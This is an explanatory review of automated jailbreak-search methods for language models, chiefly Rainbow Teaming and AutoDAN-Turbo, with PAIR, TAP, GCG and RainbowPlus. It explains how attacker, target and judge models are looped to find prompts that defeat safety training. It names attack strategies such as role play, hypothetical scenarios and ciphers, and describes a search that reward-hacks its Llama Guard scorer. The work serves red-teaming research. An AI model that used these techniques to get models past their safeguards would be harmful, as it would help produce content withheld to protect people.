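# Rainbow Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo: automated search for diverse jailbreak strategies

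## What automated jailbreak search looks for and how success is counted

Rainbow Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo are automated methods for finding jailbreaks in large language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a chat model to produce content its developers trained it to withhold, such as help with a crime. Both methods use language models for red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. They look for many kinds of jailbreak, whereas earlier programs mostly looked for one prompt that worked. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks into a grid whose categories people chose in advance. In *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), the system builds its own library of attack strategies.

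People first red-teamed language models by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 attacks from early efforts at the AI company Anthropic. Manual red teaming is expensive and covers only the attacks that the people hired for it think of.

### The loop of attacker, target and judge

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a second model to write the attack prompts. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target (the model under attack) answers it, and a judge, usually another model, decides whether the answer is harmful. Nearly all later methods are variations on this procedure. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as finding, for a harmful goal G, a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True. This definition requires only a single prompt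 and leaves the meaning of success entirely to the judge. Most of the difficulties described below come from one of these two features.

Perez and colleagues wanted many prompts. They first sampled half a million questions from an attacker model and put them to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. About 3.7% of the questions, or 18,444, drew an offensive reply. The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with the judge's verdict as the reward. In the most aggressive setting, more than 40% of its questions succeeded, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible" because the attacker repeatedly generated questions about what someone would do if they were invisible.

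A year later Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, did without the attacker model. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens to a request and changes it step by step to make the target more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The strings are usually gibberish to people. GCG uses gradients, so it needs the weights of at least one model, though some of the resulting strings also worked on models whose weights were secret. It keeps only the string with the lowest loss. *AmpleGCG* (2024) points out that this discards many other strings that would have worked, and that a handful of known strings is easy to patch.

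PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), went back to readable prompts and black-box attacks, which need only the target's text output. PAIR gives the attacker one objective. If the judge rejects the result, the attacker gets back the prompt, the answer and the score, and tries again. The standard set-up runs thirty of these conversations in parallel for at most three rounds each, and stops at the first success. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), from *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), adds branching and pruning. The attacker writes four variants of each prompt, and an evaluator discards any that have drifted from the request before they are sent to the target. Only the ten best-scoring attempts go on to the next round. On fifty requests put to GPT-4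 Turbo, TAP found a jailbreak for 84%, compared with 48% without branching.

### Why one working prompt is not enough

PAIR and TAP each start from one human-written request and end with one prompt. This works for getting an answer to that request, but it is awkward for mapping a model's weaknesses because, as Samvelyan and colleagues object, the human effort grows in proportion to the number of prompts wanted. The objective also doesn't reward novelty, so nothing pushes the search to try other tricks once it has found one that works. Liu and colleagues add that these methods give the attacker no knowledge of jailbreaking to draw on. Both groups were presenting a rival method, and their criticism is a little harsh on PAIR, whose attackers start from three different instructions (logical appeal, appeal to authority and role play), though it has no planned variety beyond these.

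Variety matters for diagnosis because a test covers only the kinds of input it includes. Perez and colleagues note that if no prompt draws a harmful reply, that is evidence of low risk only on the distribution of prompts sampled.

The evidence is more concrete for training. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to refuse while GCG continually attacked it. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, GCG succeeds 69.5% of the time against Zephyr, a similar model without this training, and 5.5% of the time against the hardened model. PAIR's success rate falls only from 58.8% to 48.0%, and TAP's from 66.5% to 60.8%. The training protected the model against GCG, but much less against the readable prompts that PAIR and TAP produce. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several dissimilar attacks for robustness to generalise.

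Prompts that look different can use the same attack strategy, which is a reusable way of framing a request. If one strategy is applied to a single request in a hundred different wordings, a developer who trains the target to recognise that strategy has dealt with all hundred prompts. The developer would learn much more from ten prompts that use ten unrelated framings.

Self-BLEU, the usual measure of variety, does not capture this difference. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how much two texts share the same runs of words. Self-BLEU compares each prompt in a collection with the others, so a low value means little overlap. Samvelyan and colleagues ran PAIR with their own attacker model and found a self-BLEU of 0.74, against 0.51 for Rainbow Teaming on the same requests. This supports the complaint about repetitive prompts but does not show how varied the strategies are. Thoroughly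 rewording Alpha would lower self-BLEU without adding a strategy, and stock phrasing shared by two distinct strategies would raise it.

*Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey by Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), treats strategies and search as complementary, because known strategies can guide a search and the prompts it finds can yield new strategies. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) classifies attack methods by what they vary. GCG varies tokens, while PAIR, TAP and Rainbow Teaming vary prompts, and AutoDAN-Turbo varies written descriptions of strategies. The paper's own system varies the program code that carries out the attack.

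### Two rates with one name

Nearly all these papers report an attack success rate (ASR). Lin and colleagues give the standard formula, the number of successes divided by the size of the test set, and note that studies differ in what they count as a success. Studies differ just as much in the denominator they use, and two choices of denominator matter for Rainbow Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo.

*Collection ASR* is the share of prompts in a collection that get an unsafe response from the target. *Fixed-request ASR* is the share of requests on a predetermined list that the target fulfils.

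A hypothetical example shows how much collection ASR and fixed-request ASR can differ. Suppose Method A generates 100 prompts and 92 of them draw an unsafe response, so its collection ASR is 92%. Those responses are then checked against a fixed list of fifty requests, R1 to R50. Forty of them answer R3, thirty answer R17, and fourteen are spread over seven other requests. The remaining eight are unsafe but match nothing on the list. The target has therefore fulfilled nine of the fifty requests, so the fixed-request ASR is 18%.

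Method B makes up to twenty attempts at each request on the same list and gets thirty requests fulfilled, or 60%. If each success took ten attempts on average, B sent 700 prompts, of which about 4% worked. Whether A or B is the better attack depends on whether success is counted per request or per prompt.

Samvelyan and colleagues report that about 92% of the prompts in Rainbow Teaming's finished grid draw unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B, a small chat model from Meta. When Liu and colleagues ran the method against the same model on a fixed list of 400 requests, it scored 19.8%. Much of the gap is probably due to counting success over a fixed list of requests instead of the prompts in the finished grid, but not all of it, since Liu and colleagues also used a different judge and their own set-up of a competitor's method.

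Smaller choices also affect ASR. In some tests, Samvelyan and colleagues draw four responses to each prompt and count a success if any of them is harmful. Mazeika and colleagues found that response length alone could shift ASR by up to 30% under older judges that search for stock phrases, and called comparisons across papers "effectively meaningless" without a common setting.

### The lists and the judges

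Their remedy, HarmBench, contains 510 harmful behaviours, of which the 400 purely textual ones are the fixed list in the comparison above. Half of these 400 are plain requests, a quarter ask for copyrighted text, and a quarter come with a passage of context that makes the request specific. The team fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 13B to judge responses to everything except the copyright requests. A response counts as a success if it is a clear attempt to comply, even a poor one, such as code that does not run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safety from its competence.

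JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 behaviours in ten categories. Each behaviour is paired with a harmless request on the same topic to catch models that refuse too much. Fixed lists like this become less useful over time, and Gautam and colleagues note concerns that models have saturated them or been trained on them.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted competence back in. They had tried to reproduce a published jailbreak and got answers that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their benchmark has 313 forbidden prompts, but other researchers also borrow its scoring rule for their own lists:

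score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A judge model sets "refused" to 0 or 1 and grades specificity and convincingness on a five-point scale, which the rule rescales to between 0 and 1. A refusal therefore scores 0. An answer with 0.5 for specificity and 0.75 for convincingness scores 0.625, whereas under a plain ASR it would count as much as a full answer. This matters because Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make the target less capable.

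In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to label a prompt or a response "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, to name the category violated, from a list of six that includes "violence and hate" and "criminal planning". The probability the model assigns to the word "unsafe" can also serve as a graded score. By default, Llama Guard checks whether a response breaks a policy, which is a looser test than whether the response fulfils a given request.

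### What a judge's errors do to the result

Chao and colleagues' JailbreakBench compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 9.0% of the harmless cases. The HarmBench judge missed 12.7% and wrongly flagged 26.8%. A simple stock-phrase matcher wrongly flagged 64.2% of the harmless cases.

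If p is the true success rate, m the share of jailbreaks a judge misses and f the share of harmless responses it wrongly flags as jailbreaks, the reported rate is p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f. With the measured error rates, an attack that truly succeeds 10% of the time would have an ASR of 33% under the HarmBench judge, and one that truly succeeds 80% of the time would have the same ASR under Llama Guard. These figures are only illustrative, because error rates vary with the material and a third of the 300 cases used to measure them were harmless examples chosen to resemble harmful ones.

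Measured success depends heavily on the judge. Souly and colleagues found that the HarmBench judge and their own scoring rule, StrongREJECT, were almost unbiased against human ratings, while phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when Gautam and colleagues used the StrongREJECT criteria for yes-or-no verdicts, only 66.5% of the reported successes were real on average, because the judge mistook discussion of a harmful topic for compliance. Criteria that asked directly whether the response enabled harm raised the figure to 91.3%. Samvelyan and colleagues tested a target model on the JailbreakBench behaviours with 1,000 Rainbow Teaming prompts. The benchmark's judge counted successful jailbreaks for 7 behaviours, and Llama Guard for 41. The error rates above would suggest the reverse. The difference may arise because Samvelyan and colleagues gave Llama Guard the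 behaviours themselves as its categories.

Search makes a judge's errors matter more, because it selects for whatever the judge accepts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses as jailbreaks, and a method can make ninety attempts at a request, as PAIR can. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is about 60%, and a method that stops at the first success will stop there. Chao and colleagues therefore chose Llama Guard for their PAIR experiments because it raised few false alarms, even though it missed nearly half the jailbreaks in their test. Mazeika and colleagues recommend measuring the final result with a judge that the search never used, and found that several earlier papers had not done so.

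## Rainbow Teaming: searching a grid of risks and attack styles

Rainbow Teaming gets its variety from quality-diversity search, which looks for solutions that are all effective but differ along chosen features. It adapts an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains with the example of robot design. An engineer who wants fast robots of many builds chooses speed as the measure of performance and height and weight as the features to vary. Dividing height and weight into bands gives a grid. The algorithm generates some random designs and puts each one in the cell that matches its height and weight, keeping only the fastest design per cell. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of its design, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight. The copy goes into the cell that matches its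 height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. The engineer ends up with the fastest design found for each combination of height and weight.

Keeping all the designs in one grid also helps the search. When a design is hard to improve directly, a few changes to a robot from a distant cell may produce a better design for the same cell. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching and cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions than separate searches for each cell did.

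### One pass through the loop

Samvelyan and colleagues filled the grid with prompts instead of robots. Their grid, called the archive, has ten risk categories (such as "Fraud and Scams") along one side and ten attack styles (such as "Role Play", "Slang" and "Misspellings") along the other. To seed the archive, the attacker writes prompts for the risk categories from scratch and rewrites them in the various styles.

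As an example, label the risks A to J and the styles 1 to 10. The program draws a parent prompt uniformly at random from the archive, say the one in cell C4, and separately draws a destination, say H9. The attacker, a Llama 2 70B model that the paper calls the Mutator, rewrites a copy of the parent to fit risk H and then style 9, leaving the original in C4. The program discards the new prompt if its BLEU score against the parent is 0.6 or more, which removes about 24% of candidates. Otherwise, the target answers the new prompt. A judge, also a Llama 2 70B model, compares that answer with the target's answer to the prompt now in H9 and picks the more harmful one, without seeing either prompt. It makes the comparison four times, twice in each order, because the order of two texts can bias a language model's choice. If the new answer wins the vote, the new prompt replaces the one in H9. Otherwise,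 the program discards it.

MAP-Elites measures a new solution to find which cell it belongs in, whereas Rainbow Teaming selects the cell first and instructs the attacker to write a prompt for it. Prompts therefore don't need to be classified, and the attacker can't skip whole categories. The drawback is that a cell's label shows only what the attacker was asked to write, and nothing in the loop checks that the prompt in H9, for example, uses style 9.

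### Choosing the destination

The program favours destinations where the archive is weak. Let F(z) be the fitness of cell z, which is the probability Llama Guard gives that the response to the cell's current prompt is unsafe. The chance of choosing z should then be

p(z) ∝ exp(−F(z)/t)

where t, the temperature, is 0.1. A cell with fitness 0.2 is exp(0.7/0.1), or about 1,100, times likelier to be the destination than a cell with fitness 0.9. The paper's pseudocode omits the minus sign, which would make the stronger cell 1,100 times likelier, although the comment beside the formula and the main text both describe a bias towards low fitness. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), repeats the formula without the sign. It is almost certainly a misprint, but anyone who implements the method from the pseudocode will get the opposite search.

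At this temperature, sampling strongly favors cells with low fitness. If one cell has a fitness of 0.2 and the other 99 have 0.9, the weak cell receives about 92% of the draws. A cell at 0.9 is only 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one at 1.0, so the draws spread out again once the whole archive is strong. Fitness affects only which cell is chosen as the destination, and the pairwise judge alone determines which prompt stays there.

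### Results on the models of 2023 and 2024

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the loop for 2,000 iterations against several now-outdated chat models. These runs produced the ASR of about 92% on Llama 2-chat 7B, with GPT-4 as an independent judge. It was about the same for Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Larger models were not protected by their size, since the rate was at least 90% for Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

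The team argues that a shared archive helps because a prompt that works for one risk can serve as a "stepping stone" to a prompt for another. They tested this against two reduced versions of the method. In one, the attacker writes every candidate from scratch, without seeing archived prompts. In the other, it rewrites archived prompts only within their own cells. The full method beat both on Llama 2-chat 7B. The team also used the method to find trivia questions that a small model gets wrong. In that test, the version without stepping stones filled 90% of the grid, compared with 97% for the full method. Reusing old prompts helped, but most of the coverage in the trivia test came from asking for every combination in the grid.

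The team also tested each finished archive on other models. The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response in four tries, as classified by Llama Guard.

| Archive built against | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95 | 57 | 64 | 67 | 48 |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36 | 90 | 82 | 75 | 66 |
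| Mistral 7B | 1 | 10 | 96 | 65 | 12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 16 | 93 | 93 | 41 |

Prompts found against the Llama models often worked on the weaker models, but an archive built against Mistral was almost useless against Llama 2. A weak model is therefore a poor substitute for a strong one, presumably because the search doesn't need to find better prompts when crude ones already work. Samvelyan and colleagues take the 66% on GPT-4o as a sign that open and closed models do not differ significantly, but the table does not support that conclusion, because results on GPT-4o ranged from 12% to 66% depending on the archive.

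None of these targets had a system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's message. When the team gave Llama 2-chat 7B its original system prompt, which stresses safety, and ran the search again, the ASR fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-4 as the judge and from 95% to 74% with Llama Guard. Meta had already withdrawn that prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless questions.

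The two judges differ by 23 points in that test, so it matters how well each matches human opinion. Four authors labelled 100 responses without knowing which runs they came from. They agreed with one another 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% and with Llama Guard 78%. They rated 70% of the responses unsafe, between GPT-4's 66% and Llama Guard's 77%. These results support the overall rates reasonably well but individual verdicts less well, because raters who labelled at random in these proportions would still agree nearly 60% of the time. The raters also worked from Llama Guard's own list of harms. In a cybersecurity version of the search, human experts were stricter than the automated classifier. The classifier counted every archived prompt as a success against all four targets, while the experts put the rates between 80% and 94%.

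### The similarity filter and the pairwise judge

Removing the BLEU filter raises the ASR from 0.92 to 0.99, but it also makes the prompts more alike, raising self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.79. The categories overlap, so a prompt that works well in one cell can spread through the grid with only minor changes. A team that tuned the method for ASR alone would therefore remove the filter and get a hundred near-copies.

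Another experiment replaced the pairwise judge with a score, Llama Guard's probability that a response was unsafe. A new prompt took the cell if its response scored higher than the current prompt's. The final archive did better than the standard version when Llama Guard measured it but worse when GPT-4 did. The search had exploited the scorer, a failure known as reward hacking. The score also has a ceiling of 1.0, and the archive almost stopped changing once its prompts reached it. With pairwise comparison the archive kept improving, because one response can always be more harmful than another. Samvelyan and colleagues give these two faults as their reasons for preferring pairwise judging.

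### From 92% of prompts to 7 of 100 behaviours

The 92% is a collection ASR, and the attacker could ask for anything that fitted the risk category. The JailbreakBench test kept the ten attack styles but replaced the risk categories with the benchmark's 100 behaviours. The benchmark's own classifier, the stricter of the two judges, counted only 8 of the 1,000 prompts as successful, and those 8 covered the 7 behaviours mentioned earlier. PAIR, with the same attacker model and 2,000 prompts, succeeded on 1 behaviour according to that classifier. According to Llama Guard, PAIR succeeded on 11 behaviours and Rainbow Teaming on 41.

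Rainbow Teaming outperforms PAIR under both classifiers, though its lead under the stricter one is small in absolute terms, and PAIR had reached 4 behaviours in earlier tests with a different attacker. With a fixed request and the stricter classifier, fewer than 1% of Rainbow Teaming's prompts worked, even with four tries each. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their open-ended search is less likely to produce a prompt for a specific behaviour, which they consider some protection against misuse.

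The search also takes a lot of compute. Each iteration makes two calls to the attacker, one to the target and four to the judge, for a total of 14,000 calls over a full run. Each call handles a batch of at least 16 prompts, so a run processes at least 224,000 inputs. A typical run took about two days, and the team had 128 to 256 A100 GPUs available. Even so, Samvelyan reports that the method has helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

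Rainbow Teaming reports two further limits. People must set the categories before the search starts, and each cell keeps only one prompt, so a ten-by-ten grid yields a hundred prompts however long the search runs.

### RainbowPlus and the return to scores

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold any number of prompts. Its attacker writes 20 candidates per iteration. A small Llama Guard model estimates the probability that each response is unsafe, and every candidate whose response scores above 0.6 joins the cell. After 1,000 iterations against Mistral's Ministral 8B, the archives held 10,418 prompts on average.

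The paper's abstract reports this count alongside an ASR of 95.55%, compared with 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming. But the 95.55% is for a variant that keeps only the best-scoring prompt in each cell. The full collection scored 87.39% on the same test, still well above Rainbow Teaming. The diversity figures, which are level with Rainbow Teaming's, also come from the one-prompt variant, so they don't show how much the ten thousand prompts differ from one another.

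Rainbow Teaming did surprisingly badly in these experiments, with an ASR between 3% and 14% on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Samvelyan and colleagues withheld their attacker's instructions to prevent misuse, so anyone testing the method has to write new ones. Dang and colleagues also used an attacker with 3 billion parameters, while the original had 70 billion. They describe Rainbow Teaming as trying one candidate per iteration, compared with 20 for their own system. Some of the gap may therefore come from the number of attempts rather than the design of the archive.

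Dang and colleagues also measured RainbowPlus's fixed-request ASR on HarmBench. It averaged 81.1% over twelve models, compared with 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo. RainbowPlus took 1.45 hours on average, while AutoDAN-Turbo took 13.5, not counting its training time. The lead in ASR comes almost entirely from Llama 2 7B, where RainbowPlus scored 79.0% and AutoDAN-Turbo 36.3%. Over the other eleven models, the averages are 81.3% and 80.9%. For the open models, they took AutoDAN-Turbo's results from earlier work that used a different judge. They ran both methods themselves on two closed models. RainbowPlus scored higher on GPT-4o Mini (29.0% to 26.8%), and AutoDAN-Turbo scored higher on GPT-4.1 Nano (20.5% to 6.0%).

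RainbowPlus returns to the kind of numerical score that Samvelyan and colleagues had rejected. Dang and colleagues argue that pairwise comparison becomes too slow when cells hold many prompts. If each new prompt must be compared with every prompt already in its cell, adding M prompts to each of N cells takes on the order of M²N comparisons, whereas scoring each prompt once takes MN evaluations. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a rule that Dang and colleagues devised to compare the two methods. Comparing each new prompt with only the weakest one in its cell would make the number of comparisons grow much more slowly.

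Their design does deal with the ceiling. A prompt only has to pass 0.6, without outscoring any other prompt, so the archive keeps growing after scores reach 1.0. But the search no longer pushes towards more harmful responses once they pass the threshold.

Reward hacking remains a risk. It was detected in the original ablation only because the scores were checked against the judgments of GPT-4, a model unrelated to Llama Guard. RainbowPlus uses the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 to guide its search and the 8-billion-parameter version to evaluate its main results. Two models from the same family are likely to share blind spots, and prompts that exploit a shared blind spot would count as successes in both the search and the evaluation. The high success rates are therefore weak evidence that RainbowPlus avoids reward hacking.

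### Training attackers to fill the grid

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, train the attackers as well as storing their prompts. Four small models, all based on GPT-2, divide the attack styles among themselves, and every 400 training steps the program reassigns each style, favouring attackers that already produce it often. The grid has 14 risk categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells, and each cell stores many prompts for use in further training. For a prompt x written to order for risk c and style s, the reward is the average, over the target's responses y, of

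P(c | x, y) × P(s | x) × r(x, y)

Here r is Llama Guard 3's probability that the response is unsafe, and the other two terms are judge models' probabilities that the exchange falls under risk c and that the prompt uses style s. An attacker that ignores its instructions scores low, however harmful the response is. The score therefore checks whether prompts match their labels, which Rainbow Teaming does not do.

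The check makes a large difference to the results. When judges assigned the prompts to cells, Rainbow Teaming's prompts covered 40% to 66% of the grid, depending on the target, while the trained attackers' prompts covered 96% to 98%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the QD-Score, which adds up the harm scores of the best prompt in every cell, was 32.1 for Rainbow Teaming and 102.2 for the trained attackers. However, Wang and colleagues gave their own method a better start by first training its attackers on prompts that PAIR had improved, while Rainbow Teaming began with the raw ones. Fine-tuning on the improved prompts, with the desired risk and style stated, achieved 75% to 83% coverage before any reinforcement learning.

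The team had an unrelated model relabel the styles to test whether the result depended on their style judge. The QD-Scores fell by 2% to 10% but stayed above those of the other trained attackers. The harm scores did not change because they still came from Llama Guard 3, the model that had supplied the reward, so the worry about RainbowPlus applies here too.

Both successors allow more than one prompt per cell but still rely on categories that people defined in advance. Dang and colleagues kept Samvelyan and colleagues' ten attack styles. Wang and colleagues added an eleventh, the undisguised request.

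## AutoDAN-Turbo: learning a library of attack strategies

AutoDAN-Turbo starts without a list of attack styles. It makes jailbreak attempts on a set of requests, finds pairs in which one attempt scored higher than the other, and has a language model describe what changed. These descriptions are stored in a strategy library that the attacker uses later. Liu and colleagues define a jailbreak strategy as any text that, when added to a prompt, raises the scorer's rating of the response. This definition also admits accidental changes that merely coincide with a higher score.

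### From attempts to named strategies

The system goes through a warm-up stage, a lifelong-learning stage and a test stage. In the warm-up, the attacker makes up to 150 attempts at each of 50 requests, using any approach. The program logs every prompt, response and score, then draws pairs of attempts at random. If one attempt scored higher than the other, a model called the summarizer compares the two and writes a name and a short definition for the difference. The program stores both in the library, with the higher-scoring prompt as an example. The summarizer's prompt also includes the existing names and definitions, with an instruction not to duplicate them.

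Liu and colleagues report running their models at temperature zero, which makes a model give the same output for the same input. But the attacker's warm-up instructions vary only with the request, so at temperature zero it should have written the same prompt 150 times for each request. Presumably it ran at a higher temperature.

The lifelong-learning stage makes five passes through the 400 textual requests in HarmBench. The attacker's first attempt at a request uses no strategy. From the second attempt on, the program picks strategies from the library to suit the target's latest response, and the attacker uses them to write the next prompt. Whenever an attempt scores higher than the previous one, the summarizer looks for a new strategy. Work on a request stops when the score passes 8.5 or after 150 attempts. For the test stage, Liu and colleagues freeze the library, switch off the summarizer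 and go through HarmBench once more.

Liu and colleagues describe how the program discovered one strategy. After a third attempt at a request scored 1.0, the program instructed the attacker to avoid three strategies that had not helped. The fourth attempt scored 9.0. The summarizer named the new strategy "Future Pacing" and defined it as getting the model to imagine a future in which it has already complied, but the successful prompt refers to the past. This mismatch has little effect on the attacker, which receives the stored prompt and can copy what worked, but it matters more for a developer who reads the library as a list of the target's weaknesses.

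### Choosing a strategy from the library

The program indexes each strategy by an embedding of the earlier, lower-scoring response. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. Liu and colleagues reason that a strategy that once overcame a certain kind of refusal may work again when the target refuses in a similar way.

Suppose the target has just refused request R12, and k, the number of strategies to keep, is 3. The program finds the 2k = 6 entries whose stored responses are most similar to this refusal. Each entry also records how much the score rose when the strategy was found.

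| Strategy | Amber | Birch | Cedar | Dune | Elm | Fern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gain | 1.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The program keeps Birch, Cedar and Elm, the three strategies with the largest gains. Because Birch's gain is above 5, the attacker receives Birch alone and must use it. If Birch had gained only 1.0, the program would have kept Cedar, Elm and Amber. The best gain would then be between 2 and 5, so the attacker would receive the two strategies in that range, Cedar and Elm, and could combine them. If Cedar and Elm had also gained only 1.0, the best gain would be Amber's 1.5. Because that is below 2, the program would tell the attacker to avoid the strategies it had kept and invent another.

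The program would ignore a seventh entry with a gain of 8, because it ranks by similarity first. Gain is also a crude measure of a strategy's quality. A rise from 1 to 5 counts as much as one from 5 to 9, although only the second reaches the system's threshold for a jailbreak. The published algorithm has no step that lowers a strategy's gain when the strategy later fails, so one lucky result can keep a weak strategy near the top.

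### Results on HarmBench

Liu and colleagues tested two versions. One used Google's Gemma 7B as attacker and summarizer, and the other used Llama 3 70B in those roles. Both used Gemma 7B as the scorer. The table gives fixed-request ASR in per cent, as judged by HarmBench's classifier. The search never used that classifier, so the system could not have learned to exploit its errors directly.

| Method | Llama 2-chat 7B | GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | Average of eight targets |
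|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 13.8 | 31.6 | 22.8 |
| TAP | 8.3 | 35.8 | 26.0 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 19.8 | 51.7 | 33.1 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (Gemma 7B) | 36.6 | 83.8 | 56.4 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (Llama 3 70B) | 34.3 | 88.5 | 57.7 |

AutoDAN-Turbo leads Rainbow Teaming by 24.6 percentage points, which the abstract gives in relative terms as "74.3% higher". All of these target models are now outdated.

The responses were often poor. On the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1, which accounts for how specific and convincing a response is, the stronger version of AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 0.25 and Rainbow Teaming averaged 0.13. That version of AutoDAN-Turbo had an ASR of 57.7%, so its successful attacks averaged only about 0.43 even if every failed attack scored zero.

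In a wider comparison on 29 models, the Gemma version had an average attack success rate of 76.2%. Its rate was 83.4% on the HarmBench team's model that was trained to resist GCG, well above PAIR and TAP, but only 3.0% on Anthropic's Claude 2 and 1.6% on Claude 2.1. Plain requests with no attack succeeded slightly more often on Claude 2.1, at 2.0%.

### Why Rainbow Teaming scores 19.8 here and about 92 in its own paper

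Most of the gap on Llama 2-chat 7B probably comes from comparing a collection ASR with a fixed-request ASR. A score as low as 19.8% is plausible, since Rainbow Teaming also did badly on fixed requests in Samvelyan and colleagues' own test.

The rest is hard to attribute to particular causes because Liu and colleagues had to rebuild Rainbow Teaming without Meta's unpublished rewriting instructions. They report in the main text that their version used eight predefined strategies (the original grid had ten attack styles) and that every baseline ran for the same total number of iterations as AutoDAN-Turbo. The main text does not name their version's attacker model, give its rewriting instructions or explain how they adapted the grid to 400 separate requests. The comparison is therefore good evidence that AutoDAN-Turbo is better suited to a fixed list of requests, but weak evidence about how it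 would compare with Meta's own system.

### What a larger library adds

The Llama 3 70B version ended with fewer strategies than the Gemma version (56 versus 73) but had a slightly higher ASR. A third library, built with Llama 2-chat 7B, had only 21. Liu and colleagues gave this small library to other attackers without letting them add to it. With it, Gemma 7B averaged an ASR of 48.9% on seven targets, only 3.6 points below the 52.5% it averaged with its own library of 73.

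The choice of attacker mattered more. Against Llama 3 70B, the same 21 strategies succeeded 41.3% of the time with Llama 2-chat 7B as the attacker and 58.8% with Llama 3 70B as the attacker. When learning resumed, Llama 2-chat 7B found no new strategies against any of the seven targets, while the other attackers added between 2 and 14. The attacker's ability to invent strategies seems to limit how large the library grows.

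In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the system seven human-designed strategies from academic papers, several of which use ciphers or pictures made of characters. They added them either at the start or after 3,000 iterations in which the system had found nothing new. Adding them late helped more, perhaps because the attacker could combine them with strategies already in the library. This raised the Llama 3 70B version's ASR on GPT-4 Turbo from 88.5% to 93.4%. The Gemma version appears to gain even more, from 73.8% to 81.9%, but the main results give its starting point as 83.8%, which would turn the gain into a small loss. On Llama 2-chat 7B, the two versions gained 4.2 and 5.1 points. If seven published strategies still help after the system has stopped finding new ones, it has not found "as many jailbreak strategies as possible", contrary to the abstract.

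The 73 named strategies are not necessarily 73 different mechanisms. Liu and colleagues' example includes both "Scenario-Based Role Play" and "Hypothetical Scenarios", which are each defined as putting the model in an imagined situation. The summarizer is supposed to avoid duplicates, but a model that compares short definitions can easily miss this kind of overlap. Liu and colleagues measured variety among the prompts but not among the strategies. Ten prompts for the same request had an average BLEU overlap of 0.42 and a semantic similarity of 0.67, but the paper gives no figures for other methods. In *STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that methods that search directly in text tend to produce semantically similar prompts.

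### What "from scratch" leaves out

Liu and colleagues describe the discovery of strategies as free of human intervention. People did not supply the strategies, but they wrote the 450 requests, the attacker's instructions and the scoring criteria, and set the retrieval thresholds. The attacker can also draw on its training data. Role play and hypothetical scenarios were well-known jailbreaks before AutoDAN-Turbo found them, so the attacker may have recalled some strategies rather than discovered them.

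The more serious problem is that the system is tested on the same 400 HarmBench requests it learned from. It makes five passes through them before the test, and the library stores complete prompts from those passes as examples, so the attacker could retrieve a prompt that had already worked on the request it is given. Liu and colleagues address this with a test on requests from four other datasets, where ASR fell by less than 4 points. This suggests that the results don't depend heavily on memorised requests, but it is weaker evidence about new kinds of harm, since those datasets include other general lists such as AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published with GCG.

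The efficiency claim also leaves out the queries used for learning. In the test stage, AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of 6.72 queries to the target for each success, compared with 52.56 for PAIR and 51.70 for TAP. But the ASRs in the main results correspond to a learning stage of 50,000 queries per target. AutoDAN-Turbo uses about 46 fewer queries per success than PAIR, so it would need nearly 1,100 successes on a single target to make up for the learning stage. Reusing the library on other targets spreads the learning queries over more successes, and the transfer results suggest that this works. AutoDAN-Turbo also benefited from extra test queries for longer, as it was still improving at 125 queries per request, while PAIR and TAP stopped improving after about 25.

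### Searching a finished library harder

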